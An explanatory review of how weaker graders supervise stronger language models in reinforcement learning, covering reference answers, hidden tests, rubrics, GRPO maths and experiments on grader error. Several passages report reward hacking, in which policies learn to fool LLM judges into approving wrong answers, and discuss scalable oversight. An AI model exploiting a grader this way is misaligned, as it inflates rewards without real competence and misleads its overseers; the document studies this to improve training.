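# Reference answers, hidden tests and rubrics: how weaker graders judge stronger AI models in training

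## How a grader steers training, and what it can be told in advance

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure marks them, and the training program adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring procedure therefore strongly influences what the model learns. Developers of large language models (programs that write text a fragment of a word at a time) use reinforcement learning late in training, after the model has learned from a very large amount of existing text. Much of the recent work concerns mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, and researchers have since extended it to medical, legal and financial questions.

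Grading is hardest when the model in training is better at the task than the grader. One way around this is to give the grader the correct answer, a set of tests, or a list of points that a good answer should contain, prepared in advance. With this help, a weak program or model can sometimes grade a stronger model, just as a teaching assistant with an answer key can mark an exam they would fail.

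### One round of training

Researchers call the model in training the policy. The grader, also called a verifier or judge, assigns a score called the reward. It may be a fixed rule, a test run or another language model. Lambert's introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic loop, in which the policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the grader scores them, and an optimisation algorithm changes the policy slightly based on the scores.

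Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", to which the answer is 408. A language model picks each next word partly at random, so the policy can answer the same prompt several times and produce different responses. Suppose it writes four, which end in 408, 398, 418 and 384. The grader gives a reward of 1 to the response ending in 408 and 0 to the rest. The training program then compares every reward with the average of the group:

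$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards, which measures their spread. $A_i$ is the response's advantage. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The program then changes the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Limits on the size of each update keep one group of responses from changing the policy very much.

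*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this group-relative reward, known as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The usual algorithm before it trained a second neural network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how well the policy would normally do. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

The Chinese company DeepSeek then applied the method on a large scale. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a policy called DeepSeek-R1-Zero answered 32 questions at each step, 16 times each, for 10,400 steps. A rule-based grader compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, ran programs against test cases, and gave some extra reward for correct formatting. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the policy's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

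If every response in a group earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group, because no response scores above the average. So a question is useful for training only while the policy gets it right on some attempts and wrong on others. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that groups with such uniform rewards are common even when the grader makes no mistakes.

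### How graders go wrong

If the grader accepts the response ending in 398, which is a false positive, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, and both accepted responses have an advantage of +1, so training pushes the policy towards 398 as hard as towards 408. A false negative occurs if the correct response ends in "four hundred and eight" and a rule that compares characters rejects it. All four rewards are then 0, and the policy learns nothing from the round.

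*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) treats false positives as the worse mistake because they reward the policy for bad reasoning, whereas a false negative only leaves a good answer unrewarded. This slightly understates the harm of false negatives. If the grader accepts another response in the group that ends in 408, the rejected response falls below the average, and training makes a correct answer less likely. In this example that does little harm, because the policy only learns to write its answers in digits.

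The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. A grader that accepts 6 of 60 wrong responses and rejects 8 of 40 correct ones has rates of 10% and 20%. Youden's index is one minus both rates, which is 0.7 here. A perfect grader has an index of 1, and a useless one has an index of 0.

Error rates don't show whether a mistake is exploitable, meaning that the policy can learn to cause it. Training can't amplify random errors, but if a particular phrase triggers a mistaken approval, the policy earns a reward whenever it writes that phrase and learns to write it more often. Gupta and Joshi report language-model graders that approved a response consisting of a single colon. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better at what the designers meant it to measure. DeepSeek's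 researchers say they used rules on reasoning tasks partly because they had found learned reward models susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training.

### What the grader has and the policy lacks

In reference-free grading, the grader gets only the question and the response. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) hypothesizes that such a grader can judge correctness only through its own ability to solve the problem, so grading becomes solving the problem again. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) writes this grader as R(q, r), a function of the question and the response, and a grader with a reference answer as R(q, gt, r), where gt is an answer people already accept as correct. On a test set where half the responses were right and half wrong, the small open model Qwen3-4B gave the correct verdict 92.0% of the time with the reference answer and 74.4% without it.

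Material of this kind is called privileged information. Somebody prepares it before training, and the grader can use it but the policy cannot see it. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim distinguishes it from auxiliary information, such as another model's critique of a solution. The people running the training know how to produce auxiliary information from the problem and the solution alone, but they would not know how to produce privileged information that way. Privileged information is kept from the policy because a policy that saw the correct answer could copy it, and one that saw the tests could write a program that only returns the expected outputs.

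The table gives a small example of each of the main forms.

| Form | Prompt that the policy sees | Material that only the grader has |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | A ball falls from rest from a height of 20 m. Ignoring air resistance, how fast is it moving when it reaches the ground? | 19.8 m/s |
| Hidden tests | Write a function that sorts a list of whole numbers from smallest to largest. | [3, 1, 2] → [1, 2, 3]; [ ] → [ ]; [5, 1, 5] → [1, 5, 5] |
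| Rubric | My father has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes. Should he lie down and see if it passes? | Tells the user to call an ambulance now (+10); says that the father should not drive himself to hospital (+4); advises waiting (−10) |

If the physics grader has the reference answer (some papers call it the gold answer), it doesn't need to know how to calculate the speed from the height. It only has to find the final answer in the response and decide whether it is equivalent to 19.8 m/s. This is trivial for "19.8 m/s" and slightly harder for "√392 m/s" or "about 71 km/h". A checker that matches characters may get even simple comparisons wrong, such as treating 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. The grader compares only the final answer, so a response that reaches 19.8 by a faulty argument earns the full reward.

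With hidden tests, the grader runs the function on each input and compares the output with the expected one, which doesn't require a language model. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes how tests give lopsided evidence. Failing a test is good evidence that a program is wrong, but passing them all shows only that it has none of the faults the tests check for. A function that removes duplicates before sorting passes the first two tests in the table and fails the last, whose list contains two fives. Without that test, the grader would have accepted the function.

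Of the three methods, a rubric leaves the grader the most to do. The grader has to decide whether the reply meets each criterion. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. A reply that urges the user to call an ambulance and doesn't mention driving earns 10 of 14, or 0.71. The grader needs reading comprehension but almost no medical knowledge to decide whether a reply tells the user to call an ambulance. A criterion such as "recommends a safe dose" would require medical knowledge, unless the rubric specified the dose.

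These forms can also be combined. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) builds checklists for grading AI agents that operate ordinary software. The checklists contain data that the agent has to find for itself, such as the true location of a tumour in a medical scan. Models other than the grader can also receive hidden information. *Le Critique* (2026) gives reference solutions and other hidden material to a value function, a model that predicts during training how well a half-written response will turn out.

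In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei describes this kind of preparation as front-loading, where somebody researches the task before training so that every later check is quick. Preparation does not always make checking quick. For the prompt "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous Dutch players helps, but checking many replies would still take work, since a correct reply may name someone who is not on the list.

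### Weaker, cheaper, or neither

A grader is weaker than the policy if it would solve fewer of the same tasks unaided. Elasky and colleagues measured this for five pairs of models, in which the weaker model judged the stronger one's answers without any privileged information. On competitive programming problems, Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% alone and its judge, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65.2%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The gap is 8.5 points in the first case and 50 in the second, so knowing only that a grader is weaker gives little idea of how hard its job is. Grading is also a somewhat different skill from solving, and the judges' solving ability did not predict which of them would benefit from a second model's critique.

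By this measure, the grader that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero was about as weak as a grader can be. It was a rule that compared two numbers, and it couldn't solve any competition problems itself. It could grade the model's answers because someone had already supplied the correct ones.

A cheap grader is not necessarily weaker than the model it grades. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical, legal and financial tasks with rubrics, and compared different language models as graders. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost an estimated $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Always using Gemma gave scores about one point in 100 lower, on average, than using the best grader in each comparison. But the policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (weights), while Gemma has 26 billion, so the cheap grader was,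 at least by size, stronger than the models it graded.

In the same experiments, Qwen3 8B also graded a policy that started as a copy of itself, so the two began with equal ability. That policy finished below its untrained baseline on the harder medical tasks, even though Qwen3 8B had agreed with the frontier models' verdicts before training about as well as Gemma 4 26B had. Plesner and colleagues do not establish why it failed, and one run is limited evidence, but the result is a reason not to assume that weak graders are good enough because cheap ones can be.

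A proof assistant's verdict doesn't depend on any model's ability. Lean, the best known in this field, is a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. A proof that passes is valid whether a student or the strongest available model wrote it. The weak point is the translation of the problem into the formal language. Gupta and Joshi stress that Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody still has to make sure that this statement expresses the intended problem.

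### Why the question sharpens as policies improve

Graders that rely on their own judgement get worse as the model they mark gets better. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without a reference answer that accepted 32% of wrong responses from weaker models and 83% from stronger ones. A plausible reason is that a strong model's mistakes look more like correct work. The grader was tested on fixed sets of responses outside training, and Gupta and Joshi treat a similar decline in graders with a reference answer as a hypothesis. Those graders may hold up better, because a reference answer such as 19.8 m/s stays correct however good the policy becomes, and comparing a number with it gets no harder. *DeepSeekMath* had already noted that an old learned reward model may not be sufficient to supervise the current policy, and it tried retraining the reward model on the policy's newer responses.

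The wider problem of supervising systems more capable than the supervisor is called scalable oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe the usual setup as a weaker but trusted judge, perhaps a human, overseeing a powerful model that nobody can simply trust. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two copies of the powerful model argue before the judge. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) instead has the weak model criticise an answer, which the strong model then revises. Such methods get help during marking, often from the models under supervision, whereas an answer key or test suite is prepared in advance. Human judges are not a safe fallback. In one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate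 Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Checks against reference answers and tests, by contrast, underlie most open reasoning models.

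## Why grading without a reference answer is close to solving the problem

Suppose the policy answers 14.0 m/s to the question about the falling ball, whose correct answer is 19.8 m/s. A grader with the reference answer compares the two numbers and rejects the response. Without the reference answer, the obvious check is for the grader to solve the problem itself. If it gets 19.8 m/s, it rejects the response. If it leaves out the same factor of two that the policy left out, it also gets 14.0 m/s and accepts the response.

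The general case for reference answers follows the same lines:

- A grader can't call an answer right or wrong without a standard to hold it against.
- Without a reference, the grader has to supply the standard itself.
- The standard it supplies is its own solution, which is right only as often as the grader can solve the problem.
- A reference answer brings the standard in from outside, so the grader no longer has to solve anything.
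- What remains is comparing two answers, and that is easier than finding one.

If all of this holds, a grader without a reference can teach a policy very little that the grader can't already do. The contestable claims are that graders mark answers by solving the problem themselves and that a question never contains any other standard they could use.

### The grader as a hidden solver

*Competence, Not Accuracy* expresses the argument as a formula. In its model, the grader works out its own answer, without being influenced by the response, and accepts the response only if the two answers agree. The grader's answer is right with probability $c$ and otherwise equally likely to be any of the $k - 1$ wrong answers. A multiple-choice question with four options has $k = 4$, while a free-text question has, in effect, an unlimited $k$.

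The grader accepts a correct response whenever its own answer is right, so it accepts a share $c$ of correct responses. It accepts a wrong response only if it reached the same wrong answer, which happens with probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$. The difference between these two rates is Youden's index, $J$.

The AUC is the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect grading gives 1. A grader that can only accept or reject wins the comparison if it accepts the correct response and rejects the wrong one, and it ties if it treats both alike. Adding the probability of a win to half the probability of a tie gives half of one plus Youden's index:

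$$J = c - \frac{1-c}{k-1} = \frac{ck-1}{k-1}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \frac{1+J}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}$$

| Grader | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 25%, four options | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Solves 40%, four options | 40% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Solves 40%, free text | 40% | almost none | 0.70 |
| Solves nothing, compares with a reference | 95% | 5% | 0.95 |

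A grader that solves a quarter of four-option problems does no better than guessing, so its verdicts carry no information. A grader that solves 40% has some value. It does better on free-text problems, because two independent wrong answers almost never match, but it still rejects 60% of correct responses. The last row assumes a grader that compares correctly 95% of the time, whether the response is right or wrong. Yan and colleagues report 92.0% for the small model Qwen3-4B, which suggests that this assumption is only slightly generous. Without a reference, a grader would have to solve 90% of free-text problems or 92.5% of four-option ones to match the grader in the last row.

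The formula gives a ceiling on the AUC, because random noise in the verdicts pulls the AUC towards 0.5. *Competence, Not Accuracy* tested the formula with Claude Sonnet grading Claude Haiku. Sonnet is the larger model, though Haiku answered slightly more of the factual questions unaided. On five-option questions from research mathematics, Sonnet solved 26.7%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. The ceiling was 0.542, and the measured AUC was 0.489. On factual questions, Sonnet solved 56.7%, the ceiling was 0.783, and the measured AUC was 0.735.

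In one result, Haiku exceeded the formula's limit. It could solve 54% of a set of graduate-level science questions, for which the formula allows an AUC of at most 0.694, but it graded responses to them with an AUC of 0.794. One possible reason is that a written response, with its reasoning, helps the grader solve a problem it would fail from scratch. If so, grading is somewhat easier than solving even without a reference. The other possible reason is that the test compared responses to different questions. A grader that can tell which questions are hard can score above 0.5 on such a test without checking any answers, because easy questions get more correct responses.

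That distortion can be large. Sonnet's AUC on the factual questions was 0.855 across all pairs of responses but 0.735 across pairs answering the same question. The lower figure is the relevant one for GRPO, which compares each response only with others to the same prompt.

The most direct evidence on whether real graders behave like this imaginary one comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which had 15 models solve problems and then grade one another's solutions without references. The graders often wrote their own solution and compared the response with it. In 39.1% of the cases where graders rejected a correct response to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake. Graders also rejected more correct responses as the problems got harder.

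Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found the same dependence in business and finance, where professionals wrote 160 questions and marked the models' responses. They gave each grader pairs of responses, one right and one wrong, and measured its agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o, the best of the six models at answering the finance questions, scored 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on those it had got wrong. Using its own answer as the reference raised the first figure to 0.86 and lowered the second to 0.16. With a correct reference from an expert, GPT-4o reached 0.83 even on the questions it had got wrong.

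Graders also judge less accurately than their solving ability would allow. *S2J* (2025) defines the "solve-to-judge gap" as the rate at which a model misjudges responses to problems it can solve. In the formula this rate is zero, because a grader whose own answer is right accepts every correct response and rejects every wrong one. So solving ability sets an upper limit on how accurately a grader can judge without a reference, and a particular grader may be well below it.

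### Mistakes that the grader shares with the policy

The formula does not include the policy's ability, so it implies that a grader that solves 40% of problems is equally useful for a weak policy and a strong one. This result depends on the assumption that the grader's mistakes are independent of the policy's. That assumption is doubtful for language models, which learn from much the same text and make the same plausible mistakes.

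*Competence, Not Accuracy* allows for this with a collusion rate ρ, the probability that the grader's own answer matches a wrong response. The AUC is then $\frac{1}{2}(1 + c - \rho)$. With four options and $c = 0.4$, independent mistakes give ρ = 0.2 and the AUC of 0.60 in the table. If the grader instead repeats the policy's wrong answer half the time, the AUC falls to 0.45, and the grader would favour wrong responses over right ones even though it solves 40% of the questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

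Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models and found that the more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work, perhaps partly because they had already checked it. Qwen3 models rechecked themselves in 96% of their solutions without being asked. Graders from a different family of models did better, but using them only partly solves the problem if the families share some of their errors.

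The AUC also depends on how good the policy is. The grader Gupta and Joshi cite is Qwen2.5-72B, from a test by Zhou and colleagues. It accepted far more wrong mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B than from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, although it had more than twice as many parameters as either. Nearly all the graders tested showed the same pattern in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, while their acceptance of correct responses rose only slightly as the policies improved.

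Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak models make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves or getting a sum wrong, while strong models more often miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there. An automated count supported this, finding fewer surface errors in the solutions of better models. A pure hidden solver would look only at the final answer, but real graders evidently also use surface errors, and lose that help as the policy improves. The result may also reflect a higher collusion rate, if the mistakes that survive in strong models are the ones every model tends to make. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

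A more capable grader does not reliably remove this difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, grading accuracy levelled off at around 65%, against 50% for chance, even among graders that were better at solving problems in general. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B also shrank when the two graded the strongest models. None of these tests involved training a policy on the grader's verdicts.

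### Training against a reference-free grader

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Chenyu Zhou (not the lead author of *Variation in Verification*) trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The grader was the same model, and it received the question and the response but no reference answer. Training used direct preference optimisation instead of GRPO, favouring responses the grader accepted over those it rejected.

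Zhou added a hidden anchor, which checked each final answer against the known correct one. Neither the policy nor the grader saw it, and it wasn't used in training, so it measured what the policy had actually learned. Over two rounds of training, the grader's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy on the hidden anchor stayed at about 0.20. Most of the extra approvals went to wrong answers. The grader accepted 65% of these before training and 91% after it. Its Youden's index fell from 0.31 to 0.06, where 0 means a grader can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

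In a control run, Zhou kept the same algorithm and data but rewarded exact matches with the correct answer. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy changed by no more than 0.01. This suggests that the grader's verdicts caused the inflation.

Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy near 20% by making it answer in a fixed format without working through the problem, which left plenty of wrong answers for the grader to accept. The pass rate can exceed the accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so an accuracy of 0.21 allows a gap of up to 0.79. The observed gap was 0.74. When the policy could reason first and was right 84% of the time, the gap was only 0.09. The danger is therefore greatest on problems the policy mostly gets wrong, where it also has the most to learn.

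Zhou then tried a larger grader and a panel of graders on the responses that had fooled the 4-billion-parameter grader. Qwen3-14B, with 3.5 times as many parameters, accepted 77% of these wrong answers. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which approved a response only if all three agreed, still accepted 55%. Adding graders helped less than it might have because the three made many of the same mistakes. They unanimously passed 581 wrong answers, while independent graders with the same error rates would have passed about 497. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had taken no part in the training, was also fooled more often.

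The effect does not always occur. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and grader, the pass rate rose in three of five runs and stayed flat in the other two.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, repeated the test with GRPO and with separate graders that did not change during training. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and all but one of the graders were at least as large. None of the 12 pairings of policy and grader raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points. In the most extreme pairing, of the 0.5-billion policy with a 1-billion OLMo 2 grader, the grader accepted every answer to the new problems after 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy on them had fallen from 33% to 2%.

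Most of the errors were ordinary. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter grader accepted the answer.

Wang's results qualify Zhou's in two ways. First, larger graders did help within a model family. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader accepted about half of the wrong answers, while the other graders accepted between 76% and 99%. Second, a reward based on the correct answer raised the larger policy's accuracy by 0.054 but gave the smaller policy no detectable gain, so the grader can't explain the smaller policy's lack of progress.

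Neither experiment cleanly tests a grader weaker than its policy. Zhou's grader was a copy of the policy, and in one sense the stronger of the two, because the same model solved 93% of the problems when free to reason. Wang's only smaller grader, Qwen3-0.6B, solved about as many problems as the policy. It ended up accepting 99% of wrong answers, the same as a grader the size of the policy. Wang cites a study by Kenton and colleagues that did use a weaker grader. Weakening that grader further made the policy exploit it faster. Graders at least as capable as the policy were fooled in most of these runs, so there is little reason to expect weaker ones to do better.

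### Making the grader answer first

Zhou's grader could solve 93% of the problems, but it accepted many wrong answers. Telling it to recompute the solution and reject when in doubt hardly helped, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When Zhou required it to write down its own answer before comparing, with the response still in view, the false positive rate fell to 1.2%. Withholding the response until the grader had solved the problem gave the same rate, and the grader still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

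According to Zhou, a response on display anchors the grader, which drifts towards the answer in front of it instead of working out its own. There is a simple test for this. Suppose a grader forms its answer independently and accepts only an exact match. It can accept a wrong response only by making the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong responses more often than it makes mistakes:

$$\text{false positive rate} \le 1 - \text{solving accuracy}$$

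This is the independence bound. At a solving accuracy of 0.93 the bound is 0.07, and the grader's 0.719 was about ten times that, so it cannot have been solving the problems independently, whatever its instructions were.

Part of the improvement may have come from giving the grader more tokens (word fragments) to reason with. The ordinary grader had at most 256 for its verdict, and in some of the other experiments Zhou gave more to graders that solved the problem first. The practical advice would be much the same either way. When Zhou used the verdict of the grader that solved the problem first as the training reward, the grader accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the checks. The policy's accuracy still stayed roughly flat, so the reward prevented cheating but produced no learning in that short run.

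Having the grader answer first helps only if it can solve the problem, which is when a reference is least needed. Zhou showed this with programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, a grader picked the one it rated best, and hidden tests checked whether that program worked. With an 8-billion-parameter grader, answering first cut the gap between the grader's approval rate and the true pass rate from 0.378 to 0.227. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model graded its own programs, answering first widened the gap from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of the solutions it committed to were wrong.

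Under the hidden-solver model, grading without a reference answer teaches the policy something useful only on problems that the grader can already solve. Suppose the policy sometimes solves a free-text problem that the grader can't. The grader's own answer is wrong, so it rejects every correct response. If its answer matches one of the policy's mistakes, it rewards that mistake. Otherwise all the rewards in the group are 0 and the policy learns nothing. Rewarding the answer that most of the policy's own attempts agree on has a similar weakness, since the standard is again a model's solution.

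### Questions that carry their own standard

Some questions state the conditions a correct answer must meet, so a grader can test an answer directly. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. A filled Sudoku is correct if the original clues are still in place and each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once. For problems like these, the grader needs neither a reference answer nor its own solution. It also doesn't need to be a language model, since a short program can do the checking.

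Lu and colleagues compared solving with checking on nine sets of problems. They estimated how much more accurate a model would become if it kept answering until a second model accepted one of its answers. The gains were larger for Sudoku, 3SAT logic puzzles and school mathematics than for science, social science and common-sense questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Somebody who doesn't know the capital of Burkina Faso can't tell whether "Bobo-Dioulasso" is right by inspecting the answer.

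They list multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) among the tasks with no shortcut for checking. That may be true for a language model working without running code, but a computer can use a well-known shortcut. It multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time, and repeats this with new random columns until the remaining doubt is negligible. So whether a task is easy to check depends partly on whether someone has thought of a quick way to check it.

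Other checks can reject an answer but never confirm it. The speed of the falling ball is the square root of 2 × 9.81 × 20. A policy that forgets the square root gets 392 m²/s², and a grader that knows nothing about falling bodies can reject this because the units are not those of a speed. The wrong answer of 14.0 m/s has the right units, so it passes. In training, such a check would stop being useful once the policy had learned to get its units right. *Competence, Not Accuracy* explicitly excludes these cases from its model, naming units, boundary conditions and single steps of a supplied proof as things an easy check can handle.

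A grader can also look things up. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system in which a grader first relies on its own knowledge and searches the web if it is not confident enough. If the search turns up the answer, the grader has in effect found a reference and can compare answers instead of solving the problem. This works for facts that somebody has published in one place. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested graders on questions about perovskite solar cells, some of which asked for a median or an extreme value across many papers. Eight retrieved passages covered almost none of the data behind such a figure, and the grader needed the answer key.

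## How accurate a grader has to be for training to work

A grader with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem, but it can still make mistakes. How much these mistakes matter depends largely on whether they are random. Training can work despite a great many random mistakes.

### Random mistakes

In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues worked out what random mistakes do to GRPO. They assume that the grader accepts every wrong response with one fixed probability and rejects every correct response with another, whatever the response says. On average, a correct response then earns one minus the false negative rate, and a wrong response earns the false positive rate. The difference is Youden's index, J. Subtracting the group's average leaves this difference unchanged, so after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation σ, a correct response has a higher average advantage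 than a wrong one by

$$\text{advantage gap} = \frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the share of all responses that the grader accepts.

In the earlier example, the grader had a J of 0.7 and accepted 38 of 100 responses, so σ is 0.49 and the gap is 1.44. A perfect grader would produce a gap of 2.04. The grader's mistakes shrink the gap by about 30%, but correct responses still score higher on average, so training still pushes the policy towards them.

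This holds for any J above 0. At 0, the policy drifts without improving, and below 0, training makes it worse. Rad and colleagues call this boundary a phase transition, because a small change in the grader reverses the direction of learning. A grader can fall below 0 even if it can solve some of the problems. The grader described earlier, which solves 40% of problems but repeats the policy's wrong answer half the time, has a J of −0.1.

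The speed of learning also depends on how often the policy is already right. If $a$ is its accuracy on one prompt and $\eta$ is the size of the training steps, then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, [a(1-a)]^2$$

The policy learns fastest on prompts it gets right about half the time. With a perfect grader, learning is about 46 times slower when the policy's accuracy is 2% than when it is 50%, and it never starts when accuracy is zero.

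Rad and colleagues tested the boundary by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. The grader was a program far less capable than the model, but it could run tests, some of them hidden from the model. The researchers randomly flipped its verdicts to set its error rates. They trained the model five times at each setting, for 1,410 steps each time, and then measured what share of 594 other problems it solved on the first attempt. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

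| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Even a grader that rejected 70% of correct programs improved the policy, but one just below the boundary almost destroyed the policy's ability. Response length may explain part of that collapse. Policies that were getting worse may have written longer responses, and any response over the length limit received no reward, which would have lowered the real J further.

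The two graders with a J of 0.3 performed differently, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous. Their formula supports this only for tasks the policy mostly fails. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, σ is 0.19 for the grader with only false negatives and 0.44 for the one with only false positives, which gives advantage gaps of 1.56 and 0.68. Once the policy is right more than half the time, it learns more slowly from the grader with false negatives.

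According to Rad and colleagues, random grading mistakes slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as J is positive. A J of 0.5 would roughly double the number of steps. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because the policies trained with noisy graders were still behind when training stopped. Many training set-ups also penalise the policy for moving far from its original version. Their own analysis shows that the policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that a lower J reduces its accuracy at that point.

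### Hard tasks need very few false positives

Suppose the policy gets a task right 2% of the time, and the grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are correct and the grader accepts 19 of them. It also accepts 49 of the 980 wrong answers. Only 19 of the 68 rewarded answers, or 28%, are therefore right. If the grader accepts only 0.5% of wrong answers, about five are rewarded, and about 80% of the rewarded answers are right.

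| Policy's accuracy | False positive rate | Rewarded answers that are right | J | J/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 28% | 0.90 | 3.6 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 80% | 0.945 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 5% | 95% | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.945 | 1.9 |

J barely registers the improvement, because it depends on the two error rates and not on how many wrong answers there are to accept. J/σ does register it. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth raises the gap by about 70% on the hard task and by only 5% on the task the policy gets right half the time. (The higher values in the top two rows don't mean that hard tasks are quicker to learn. The factor $[a(1-a)]^2$ outweighs them by a wide margin.)

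On hard tasks, the false positive rate has to be small compared with the policy's success rate. In this example, it must stay below about 2% for at least half the rewarded answers to be right. Even a grader that is 95% accurate falls well short of that.

A policy can still learn when 72% of its rewards go to wrong answers, provided the grader's mistakes are random. Each correct answer is 19 times as likely to be rewarded as each wrong one, and the 49 undeserved rewards are spread at random among the wrong answers. The policy may not learn the correct answer if all 49 rewards go to a single wrong answer that the grader accepts every time. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of response are rewarded, GRPO ends up concentrating on the one the policy wrote most often at the start. A wrong answer that always passes is one of those rewarded kinds. The policy writes it 4.9% of the time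 and the correct answer 2% of the time, so by this analysis it would converge on the wrong one.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mining or Synthesis?* that accepted answers get less trustworthy as problems get harder. An automatic checker, which only compared final answers with known ones, graded a policy's attempts at mathematics problems. The researchers sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected response, then asked human experts to mark the accepted responses again. The experts rejected 28% of these responses on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. Language models given the same task missed most of these errors. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, rejected only 13% in the hardest group.

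Rao and colleagues attribute the problem to lucky guesses, meaning correct final answers reached by broken reasoning. These are false positives if the reward is meant for sound reasoning, but if only the final answer matters, the checker was often right.

### Mistakes with a pattern

The error rates don't show how the mistakes are distributed within a group of responses, which can affect what the policy learns. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, again with a test run as the grader, and flipped its verdicts at random. When they flipped every verdict in a group together, for 20% of groups, scores late in training stayed within a point of the 0.890 that the policy reached with correct grading (1 means passing every test), though the margin of error allows for a loss of nearly three points. Flipping 30% of groups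 lowered scores by two points, and flipping 40% caused large losses.

Flipping the grades of individual responses did more damage than flipping whole groups. At a 10% flip rate, the policy's best score was 0.864 with individual flips, 0.891 with group flips and 0.900 with no flips. A group whose grades are all reversed pushes the policy the wrong way, but the other groups outweigh it. Flipping individual responses gives some wrong answers the same reward as correct ones in many groups, which weakens the contrast that GRPO learns from.

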